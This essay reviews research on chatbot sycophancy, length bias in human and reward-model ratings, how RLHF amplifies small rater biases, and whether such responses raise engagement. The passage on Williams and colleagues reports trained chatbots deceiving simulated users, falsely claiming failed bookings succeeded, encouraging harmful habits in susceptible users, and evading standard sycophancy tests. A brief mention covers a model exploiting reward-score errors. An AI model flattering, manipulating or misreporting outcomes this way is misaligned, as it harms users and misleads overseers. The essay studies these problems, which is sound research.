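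But people did not dislike the critical chatbot much. In the live chat, the difference of 0.46 points was a 9% increase in the quality rating, which puts the critical chatbot at around 5 out of 7, even though it was instructed to find the participant's behaviour unacceptable. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took "neutral" responses as agreement. So the experiments compared endorsement with disapproval, while a rater will often choose between responses that are much closer together.

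Another problem with the live chat is that Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked participants for ambiguous conflicts, so some of them had presumably behaved well. For those participants, agreement was accurate and an apology may have been unnecessary. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem if the Reddit community's verdicts can be trusted.

Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement". Their experiments measured whether participants said they would use the chatbot again for similar questions, but did not track whether they came back.

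### When the user is right

Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked whether raters still favour agreement when the user is wrong. They used the Anthropic preference data that Sharma and colleagues had analysed, plus data from Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public ask their own questions and vote between two responses, usually from different models. For Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries chose among four responses.

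The language model that graded the users' claims also placed each response on a seven-step scale, from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). In two rounds of checks, its judgments about whether a response agreed inappropriately matched those of human judges about 92% of the time. The researchers then calculated a margin for each collection:

margin = P(preferred response is more agreeable) − P(preferred response is less agreeable)

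If people didn't care about agreement, the margin would be close to zero.

| Claims made by the user | Anthropic's raters | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In many pairs, the two responses were equally agreeable. Where they differed, Anthropic's raters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time, as did Chatbot Arena's voters, while the Community Alignment annotators did so about 52% of the time. Anthropic's raters clearly preferred agreement when users made valid factual claims, but only slightly preferred it when users made invalid moral claims. So part of the effect that Sharma and colleagues found probably came from raters rewarding chatbots for agreeing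 with users who were right.

The Chatbot Arena votes are more troubling because the preference for agreement was strongest for invalid moral claims and rose from 7.8% for low-stakes claims to 16.3% for high-stakes ones. Among Anthropic's raters, it fell from 12.5% to 2.9%. Chatbot Arena's voters were asking for their own purposes, while Anthropic's raters were paid to ask. People may favor agreement less when they have no personal interest in the answer. If so, training on user feedback rewards agreement more than training on contractors' ratings does.

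That conclusion is tentative, because the collections also differ in many other ways. The responses in Chatbot Arena usually came from different models, so the more agreeable one may also have been better written or more accurate. The margins don't separate agreement from such features, which Sharma and colleagues' formula was at least meant to do.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two ways in which chatbots can become more sycophantic without human ratings. Developers increasingly have a language model judge responses against written criteria. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write the criteria. They did not tell it to encourage sycophancy, but its criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers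 then trained a small Llama model on judgments that emphasized each value, and separately on judgments that emphasized the opposite. On average, models trained towards the 20 values failed to challenge claims that needed correcting 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained away from them. When the researchers picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

The other route is personalization. The researchers gave 14 models a set of 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding slightly reduced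 inappropriate agreement. When 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the user's own profile from the message, the total increase fell to between 2.4 and 3.5 points.

Nobody rated responses or retrained the models between these conditions. Past training may have made the models sensitive to profiles, but a chatbot's flattery of a user it remembers is not, by itself, evidence of what raters prefer. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so the figures do not measure how much personalization matters in ordinary use.

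### Courtesy and deference

Suppose a friend says, "I can see why you were upset, but you owe her an apology." The friend validates your feelings but still disagrees with you. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* that common tests penalize chatbots for talking like this. They borrow the idea of conversational receptiveness from social psychology. A receptive speaker acknowledges the other person's view, hedges, and points to common ground, but doesn't have to concede anything.

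The researchers took posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which the top comment blamed the poster. They scored those comments, and replies in which four chatbots also blamed the poster, on four signs of sycophancy: validation, indirectness, acceptance of the poster's framing, and positivity. The first three came from ELEPHANT, a benchmark by Cheng and others, and positivity came from Sharma and colleagues' tests of feedback. Responses with more of these signs tended to be more receptive (correlation 0.64).

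To check whether receptiveness was causing the higher scores, they had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the human comments to be more receptive without changing the verdict. It kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewritten comments scored as substantially more sycophantic, which means the tests were partly measuring courtesy rather than agreement.

In an experiment, 200 participants each compared original replies with courteous, receptive rewrites that still blamed the poster, and they liked the rewrites better. Rewriting human comments raised their quality ratings by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, and by 1.66 among participants who thought the poster was in the wrong. Participants also said the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewrite, and that they would rather take their own problems to its author. Rewriting chatbot replies raised their quality ratings by only 0.13 points,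 perhaps because those replies were already much more receptive than Reddit comments.

Isley and colleagues then measured deference in a way that does not depend on tone. They gave a chatbot the same conflict twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral account in the third person, and compared how much blame it assigned. Their score works out as

score = 0.5 + (share of conflicts judged more leniently in the poster's words − share judged more harshly) / 2

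A chatbot that ignores who is asking scores 0.5. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56, which means the share of conflicts where telling the story in the poster's words made the model more lenient was 12 percentage points higher than the share where it made the model harsher.

Courtesy can therefore be separated from deference, but encouraging courtesy can also increase deference. When Isley and colleagues simply told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's rose from 0.49 to 0.54. When each chatbot reached a verdict first and only then revised its wording, the scores barely changed, at 0.48 and 0.50. Ratings that reward courtesy might also increase deference, though the study changed only the instructions and did no training.

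These results weaken any finding based on counting a pleasant tone as a sign of sycophancy, including the ELEPHANT scores. To some extent, they also weaken Sharma and colleagues' finding that chatbots praise a text more when the user claims to have written it, since a tactful critic might soften the wording without changing the judgment. They affect the margins Bhattacharjee and colleagues calculated as well, because a soft challenge scores as more agreeable than a strong one on their scale. Some of the raters who seemed to prefer agreement may have preferred politeness.

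Cheng and colleagues made the models answer the Reddit posts with only a verdict, so tone could not have affected the 51% figure. But comparing the models with the Reddit community assumes that the community is correct. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, participants judged 27% of the time that the poster was not in the wrong, even though the top comment and a chatbot had both blamed the poster. A chatbot that sides with a poster may be lenient towards everybody, or may reasonably disagree with Reddit.

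The objection barely applies to the experiment on misconceptions, in which the preferred response was false, or to the two experiments with imagined conflicts. In those two, the critical reply copied the style of the agreeable one, and making the replies warmer and more informal had no significant effect on their quality ratings. Participants still rated the agreeable reply higher, by 0.64 points in one experiment and 0.90 in the other. The live chat result is weaker evidence, because a chatbot instructed to find someone's behaviour unacceptable may also have sounded harsh, which could explain some of its 0.46-point deficit.

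## Whether a preference for long and polished answers is a form of engagement

The critics' first premise covers unneeded length as well as flattery and agreement. People who enjoy praise have a reason to come back for more, but it is less clear why anyone would come back for longer answers. There is good evidence that people and reward models favour long responses, but much less that long responses keep people using a chatbot.

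### How much of the reward came from length

Chatbots tend to write longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from this extra length. They trained small Llama models on three sets of preferences. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model had written deliberately better and worse replies, so no one had to rate them.

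The team sorted responses from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide, so that each group contained responses of about the same length. If training had improved the responses in other ways, their scores should have risen within the groups too. The team averaged those rises, giving more weight to groups with more responses, and calculated

share not due to length = average rise within groups / overall rise

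| Preferences | Average tokens, before and after | Overall rise in reward | Rise at similar length | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 and 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 and 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 and 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is shaky because few responses from before training were as long as those from after it. When Singhal and colleagues strengthened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together, the share rose to 15%.

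They also tried training without a reward model. The chatbot's only reward was for getting close to a target length, set above its usual one:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

Language models then judged the results. On WebGPT, the chatbot trained this way beat the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The judges may favour length themselves, but that can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer text and won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty kept the chatbot from reaching the target by repeating itself, so it learned to write more descriptively.

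The people who compared WebGPT answers only slightly preferred longer ones, choosing them 55.7% of the time. The reward model's scores followed length much more closely, with a correlation of 0.72 among responses to the same question.

### Taking length out of the rankings

Length also affects scores on the leaderboards developers use to compare chatbots. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a chatbot's responses to 805 requests with a fixed baseline model's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that these scores were easy to manipulate. The baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition, but its score fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

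Their correction starts with a formula that predicts the judge's choices:

P(chatbot preferred to baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(M + L + D)))

M is the difference in overall strength between the two models, L is the effect of the difference in length, and D allows for some requests being harder than others. L levels off when the difference in length is very large, because a response that is already much longer gains little from extra length. Dubois and colleagues fitted the formula to the judge's choices, then set L to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long responses. The baseline's scores now ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, which wrote little more than half as much as the baseline, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places.

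The length correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. People cast the Arena's votes, so GPT-4 Turbo's judgments were probably more biased toward long answers than theirs.

The Arena's voters favour length too, though. The organization that ran the site introduced a similar correction, called style control, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry formula that ranks the models:

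P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here, s is a model's strength, and the z terms are the differences between the two responses in length, headers, lists and bold text. Each difference is relative to the total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large gap and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. The weight for length was 0.249, and the other three were between 0.019 and 0.031. One unit of the scaled length difference therefore raises an even chance of winning to about 56%.

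With style controlled, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 10th, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. The top model stayed first. LMArena's later post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the controls.

Both corrections can remove too much. If a chatbot's answers are longer because they explain its reasoning, and people choose them for the explanation, the formula may attribute the wins to length. LMSYS acknowledges this problem.

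### Length bias since 2025

People who compare chatbots still favour long answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote. In about 80,000 votes cast between February 2025 and May 2026, an answer 2.7 times as long as its rival won 13.9 percentage points more often, which is equivalent to about 10 points for an answer twice as long. Some of this may be because better models write longer answers.

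Researchers still find this bias in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models are biased, and that its methods removed only some of the biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects scores for several stylistic features at once, including length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. The biases tested in *BiasReducer* (2026) include length, sycophancy and an assertive tone.

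Presentation can affect votes even when the words are identical. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer, which appeared almost at once instead of gradually, as the model wrote it. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. These texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant versions superficial or incorrect. So when voters call one answer more thorough than another, they may be reacting to its presentation as well as its content.

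### Long responses and long conversations

XiaoIce's developers measured engagement by counting conversational turns, not words. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, uses the average number of messages a user sends per session as its measure. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) calls this "mean conversation length", but a chatbot that writes long responses could score badly on it.

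Suppose, for example, that a user reads 240 words a minute and takes 20 seconds to write each message. She needs 300 words of information, which the chatbot can deliver in three ways:

| What the chatbot does | Messages she sends | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers of 100 words | 3 | 135 seconds |
| One complete answer of 300 words | 1 | 95 seconds |
| Three answers of 300 words, two-thirds padding | 3 | 285 seconds |

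Longer answers reduce both the number of messages a user sends and the time she spends if the extra words answer her next question. If the extra words are padding, she sends the same number of messages and her time more than doubles, unless she skims the answers or gives up.

A conversation with more turns can involve less reading. In the experiment in *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who had to answer the chatbot's clarifying questions before getting its response spent less time reviewing that response, an average of 55 seconds.

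Whether people like extra turns depends on what they asked. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) had 24 people ask two chatbots questions. One chatbot answered immediately, and the other first asked three, five or seven questions of its own. For open-ended questions, such as whether any bad situation can be turned into a good one, average satisfaction was 3.64 out of 5 with the immediate answer and 4.33 after seven questions. For simple requests, such as where to watch a series, the corresponding averages were 4.36 and 4.17.

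Long conversations are not the same as continued use either. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) analysed the logs of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. The users with the longest sessions had fewer of them, while those with the most sessions had shorter ones.

### What long answers do to readers

Few studies have compared response length with what users do next. Most of the evidence is about satisfaction, and most of it is correlational. In 1,270 sessions rated by 29 users, *MemUse* (2026) found that a one standard deviation increase in response length was associated with satisfaction 0.18 standard deviations higher. The association was weaker when users referred back to earlier conversations, apparently because they disliked long responses that ignored those references.

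*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants read chatbot explanations of different lengths and judged how likely the answers were to be correct. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A rater who never has to use an answer could easily trust it more because its explanation is long, and so could a user until the answer turns out to be wrong.

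One experiment fits the critics' account better. In *Leveraging Interesting Facts to Enhance User Engagement with Conversational Interfaces* (2024), a commercial voice assistant added interesting facts while it helped people with tasks. Conversations grew 37% longer and ratings rose by 40%. Users had not asked for the facts, but they said they liked about two-thirds of them. The facts were new information, so the result does not show that padding would also keep users talking.

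Long answers also take longer to arrive, which may drive people away. When heavy traffic slowed compar:IA's chatbots, Chen and colleagues found that doubling the wait reduced the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from 23.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from the longest waits, and waiting had no clear effect on whether people returned within a week. The researchers adjusted for answer length, so these figures reflect only the effect of waiting. Some visitors may also have asked no second question because they already had what they needed.

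The same waits had no detectable effect on votes. Showing a stored answer immediately lost it many votes but did not detectably change how often visitors asked a second question, though few people who asked such short, common questions would have continued anyway. On this site, votes and further questions seem to have depended on different things.

A company can increase engagement without long responses. According to *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta controlled response length while training its character chatbots for engagement, and most new versions still raised engagement in A/B tests.

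### Separating padding from information

Defenders can reply that longer answers sometimes contain more useful information. A rater who prefers a 300-word answer to a 100-word one may be right, especially if the shorter one leaves out a step. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) tries to separate the effects of length and content in tutoring logs. Students showed more understanding after responses with concrete elaboration, even when the researchers controlled for length. Length itself was associated with less understanding and more renewed confusion. But a tutor may write more to a student who is already confused, so the length may not have caused the confusion.

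A better test would hold the content fixed and vary the length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses a similar method for other features, such as vagueness. A language model rewrites a response to make it vaguer, then writes a more concrete version of about the same length, so length cannot explain a preference between the two.

For the bread business, researchers could take the short, complete verdict and write two longer versions of equal length, one that repeats the same points in more words and one that adds an estimate of the delivery costs. Raters would show length bias if they preferred the padded version to the short one, and would be rewarding information if they preferred the version with the estimate to the padded one. To measure engagement, the researchers would then have to give the three versions to randomly chosen users and record their reading time, further messages and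 return rate. None of the studies above does all of this.

Length bias is so far poor evidence for convergence. Longer answers could raise or lower the number of messages, depending on what the extra words contain, and no study here shows that they bring people back. The case for shared failure is a little better, but only if engagement means time spent, since people who read padding spend longer with the product without benefiting. The critics have shown that people sometimes approve of length that doesn't help them, which is a fault in the ratings, but not that it leads people to send more messages or return more often.

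## How training enlarges a small bias in ratings

Raters' preferences for agreement and length are mostly slight, but training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency in the chatbot. When Singhal and colleagues trained a chatbot on the WebGPT choices, its answers more than doubled in length, though the raters had only slightly preferred longer ones. The critics' second premise is that training also amplifies flattery and agreement. That depends on how well raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, and on how strongly developers train the chatbot on the ratings.

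### A slight preference between two answers

Suppose a chatbot can answer a request in two equally good ways, one of which agrees with the user's opinion, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. The reward model scores the agreeable answer 0.2 higher, which means raters choose it about 55% of the time. In RLHF, the chatbot earns more reward the more often it gives the agreeable answer, not for matching that 55%, and only the penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far this goes. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the agreeable answer is e^(0.2/β) times as likely as the other, where β is the weight of the penalty.

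Now suppose the agreeable answer is wrong and raters notice, which lowers its reward by 1.0. It then scores 0.8 lower than the other answer, and raters choose it 31% of the time. The table shows how often the trained chatbot gives the agreeable answer in each case.

| Penalty weight β | Answers equally good | Agreeable answer wrong, and raters notice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 31% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 0.03% |
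| 0.05 | 98% | less than 0.0001% |

When the penalty has a weight of 1, the chatbot happens to match the raters' proportions, but a weaker penalty makes it exaggerate whichever preference they have. So the same training can make a chatbot agree almost always when raters see no difference in quality, and almost never when they see that agreement is wrong.

Often only some raters will notice an error. With a weight of 0.1, if 10% of them notice, the chatbot still gives the wrong answer 74% of the time. If 21% notice, the two answers are about equally likely, and if 40% notice, the chatbot gives the wrong answer 14% of the time. In this example, then, about a fifth of the raters must notice the error to cancel the bias. The bias does the most damage when fewer raters than that can tell which answer is better, perhaps on an obscure point of fact or in a quarrel where the rater has heard only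 one side.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. They consider requests in which the user states or implies a false belief. For one such request, define the following:

- A(y) is 1 if response y endorses the user's belief and 0 if it does not.
- π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes y.
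- r(y) is the score that the reward model gives to y.
- w(y) = e^(r(y)/β) is the factor by which training favours y. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the reciprocal of the penalty weight, so their formulas have βr where these have r/β.)
- Z is the average of w(y) over the starting model's responses.

Their theorem is

agreement after training − agreement before = Cov(A, w) / Z

The covariance is the average of A × w minus the product of the averages of A and w, again over the starting model's responses. It is positive if responses that endorse the belief tend to have higher weights than the rest.

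The proof starts from the best trade-off between reward and penalty, where the chatbot writes y with probability π₀(y) × w(y) / Z. This distribution is optimal because training maximizes a constant minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, and that divergence is zero only when the chatbot's distribution matches it. The trained chatbot's rate of agreement is therefore the average of A × w divided by Z. Subtracting the original rate, which is the average of A, and putting both terms over Z gives a fraction whose numerator is the covariance of A and w, because Z is the average of w.

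The theorem has a more convenient form. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree, m₁ the average weight of those responses, and m₀ the average weight of the others. Then

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the example with two equally good answers and β = 0.1, p is 0.5, m₁ is 7.39, m₀ is 1 and Z is 4.19. Agreement therefore rises by 0.38, from 50% to 88%.

If the starting model never agrees with a false belief, p is zero and training has nothing to enlarge. Shapira and colleagues point out that p is close to zero when the model is confident of the facts. But a low p offers less protection when the penalty weight is smaller. A starting model that gave the agreeable answer 1% of the time would give it about 7% of the time after training with a penalty weight of 0.1, and about 36% of the time with a weight of 0.05.

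The strength of the training can determine whether the chatbot agrees more or less. Under a heavy penalty, agreement rises if agreeing responses have the higher average score. Under a light penalty, a few very high scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and one in ten scores 3. Corrections average 0.3, so training with a heavy penalty makes the chatbot agree more. Once the penalty weight β drops below about 1.07, the few high-scoring corrections make the chatbot agree less than it did before training. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering responses could make it agree more, even if corrections had the higher average.

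### From raters' choices to scores

The theorem takes the reward model's scores as given. To trace them back to raters, Shapira and colleagues look at pairs in which one response agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it. They define the raters' bias as the average over all such pairs of the log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing response. The log-odds are positive when P is above 50%. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula and the data are unlimited, the bias equals the mean score of agreeing responses minus the mean score of corrections.

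Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without producing a positive gap. Suppose they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is absurd. Agreement wins 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds is about −0.09, so gentle training would reduce agreement. Much of the research on preference data counts how often agreement wins, which can therefore give the wrong sign for the gap. When real choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the bias predicts the gap reliably only if the bias is larger than the error in the fit.

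Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. They reason that people may favour a response because it matches their own belief. User feedback and the ratings by Anthropic's contractors are collected this way, but the ratings by OpenAI's contractors are not.

### What public reward models prefer

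The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess or an objection to a correct answer. For each question, they had a language model write 64 responses that supported the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. The share was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

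So on most questions these reward models scored truthful responses higher, and training on them should make a chatbot more likely to correct people on those questions. Style may also have affected the result. The agreeing responses came from a model told to support the user and never admit doubt, and a reward model may give higher scores to confidence or encouragement regardless of whether the response agrees with the user. The researchers did not control for length or tone.

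They then checked whether the gaps predict behaviour, using a simpler method than RLHF called best-of-N. A model writes N responses to each question and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. Increasing N raised sycophancy where the reward model had favoured agreement and lowered it where the reward model had favoured correction. This result is almost mathematically guaranteed, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the winners, though the candidates came from a different model. Even a tiny gap is enough, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. In the example with two equally good answers, picking the best of three gives the agreeable one 87.5% of the time, whether it scores 0.2 or 0.002 higher.

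The researchers also compared one openly available model before and after full RLHF and found it more sycophantic afterwards. One pair of models isn't enough to establish how general that is. Real training also differs from the theory because reward models learn from limited data, training stops before it reaches the best trade-off, and a chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the scores, as Meta found with its twelfth character model.

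### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β · log(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if m₁ is not larger than m₀. For the two equally good answers, this comes to exactly 0.2, the size of the raters' bias. They prove that, of all the chatbots that agree no more than the starting model does, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It should therefore keep as much as possible of whatever else the ratings taught.

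They derived this correction but did not train a model with it. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar but cruder penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. To use the correction, a developer would need a program that detects when a user holds a false belief and when the chatbot agrees with it, including by hint or omission. The chatbot might learn to agree in ways the program misses. The penalty would also only return agreement to the starting model's level, which may already be too high.

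### Chatbots that learn whom to flatter

The covariance result applies to each request separately, and a request can include information about the user. A preference that few users share can therefore still change what the chatbot tells those users, if the chatbot can recognize them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024).

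The researchers began with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its responses from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the cycle. In one setting, users wanted encouragement to drink, gamble or steal, and the chatbot learned to provide it. In another, a booking tool always failed and users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. It also learned to play down the risks of harmful actions that users were considering, and to endorse extreme political opinions. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training.

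In one experiment, only 2% of the users seeking help with a harmful habit rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Their profiles described them as gullible or over-reliant on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of both kinds of user, it could also learn to identify the susceptible users by their favourite colour. When the opening messages and profiles were identical, it could distinguish users only from the conversation and made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others.

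Such behaviour is hard to spot and to remove. Standard tests for sycophancy often showed no change after training. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. When the researchers had GPT-4o mini filter out harmful conversations, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them.

The use of simulated users limits these findings a good deal. The researchers decided what the users would reward, and a language model told to play someone who wants encouragement will rate encouragement highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the situations are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works, and say they meant to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it does. Every simulated conversation also got a score, whereas many real users never rate anything. The experiments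 show that a small group of susceptible users can be enough for training to produce manipulation, but they don't show that 2% of real users rate conversations the way that group did.

They also support one of the defenders' distinctions. When contractors rate answers to other people's requests, the chatbot can't tell who is rating, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. The reward here was also approval, which need not lead to more use. A user who wrongly believes that the chatbot has booked a flight has no reason to send another message, and may stop using it after finding out at the airport that there is no booking. The researchers tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, where effects on engagement might have been easier to see, but the training was too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse.

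### Warmth and errors

Raters may also reward a quality that is harmless in itself but tends to come with sycophancy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether this is true of warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They rewrote chatbot responses from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the same content. Then they trained five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, to imitate the rewritten responses.

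The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it was 11 when the user stated a false belief and 12.1 when the user also expressed emotions. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary of the study under the same title, gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm one may call coughing "an interesting response" and then cast doubt on the facts.

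The paper's abstract reports increases in errors of 10 to 30 points, well above the average on plain questions. About two-thirds of the 11-point increase appeared even when there was no false belief to agree with. So most of the damage seems to be a general loss of accuracy, with some added sycophancy.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on one of them. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Three of the models, when trained on cold, direct rewrites of the same conversations, did about as well as the originals or better. Simply instructing models to be warm also increased errors, but the increase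 was smaller and less consistent.

Nobody rated responses in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, so it supports the critics' premise only in combination with evidence that raters like warmth, and that evidence is mixed. Participants preferred the courteous rewrites in Isley and colleagues' study, but warmer wording had no significant effect on quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Courtesy was also only part of the warmth that Ibrahim and colleagues trained, which included informal language and validation of the user's feelings.

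### Sycophancy with other causes

The warmth study also suggests that RLHF is not the only cause of sycophancy. An earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), notes that such trade-offs can grow "even without explicit feedback or preference optimization". People soften the truth to spare one another's feelings, and a model that learns from their writing may pick up the link between kindness and agreement before anyone rates its answers. Williams and colleagues thought it unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the text that models learn from. Adding a profile of the user to the prompt can also increase sycophancy without further training.

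Training on judgments can also reduce sycophancy if the judge rewards correction. In the training experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a model trained with a neutral judge failed to challenge 37.9% of the claims that needed correcting. Of the 20 models trained away from values such as supportiveness, 19 failed less often than that, and of the 20 trained towards them, 19 failed more often. The average gap between the two sets was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. Training enlarged the judges' bias, but after 1,000 steps the effect was still small compared with the jump from 50% to 88% in the two-answer example.

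## Whether responses people approve of also keep them coming back

The critics' third premise is that flattery, agreement and unnecessary length keep people using a chatbot. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they would be more likely to use the agreeable chatbot again, but people often don't do what they say they will. Only the companies that run chatbots can see who returns. Two of them, Meta and OpenAI, have published enough for outsiders to test part of the premise, and OpenAI employees have told reporters more.

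### Meta's character chatbots

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* explains how Meta's researchers built 15 versions of the underlying model between January 2024 and April 2025, training them to raise engagement. They couldn't train on engagement directly, because no formula connects a small change in a model's parameters to how often people open an app, so they used approval as a stand-in. Trained annotators read a character's description and a conversation, then ranked possible replies by how engaging they were. A reward model trained on these rankings supplied the main reward in reinforcement learning. As in OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, each trial ended after a single reply.

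The researchers then ran week-long A/B tests, usually with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the old one. They measured

breadth = average over users of (periods with any use / periods in the test)

depth = total use / number of users with any use

Breadth is close to a return rate. If the periods are days and people normally chat on 2 days out of 7, an 8.8% rise in breadth means they chat on about 2.18 days.

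Depth is harder to interpret, because it leaves out anyone who never used the product during the test. Suppose nine users chat for 10 minutes each and a tenth chats for 100, so depth is 19 minutes. If five of the light users stop using the product, depth rises to 28 minutes, even though total use falls by about a quarter. So a gain in depth is reassuring only if breadth has not fallen.

Meta released eight new versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of them raised both measures. The biggest gain in depth was 19.4%. These are the results for three of the versions:

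| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Training on annotators' opinions of single replies usually led other people to use the product more over a week, even though many of the annotators were judging conversations they hadn't taken part in.

Some of the gains had other causes. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a version limited to text. Version 10 could also send pictures unasked, and breadth rose by another 2.1%, though Meta had made other improvements too.

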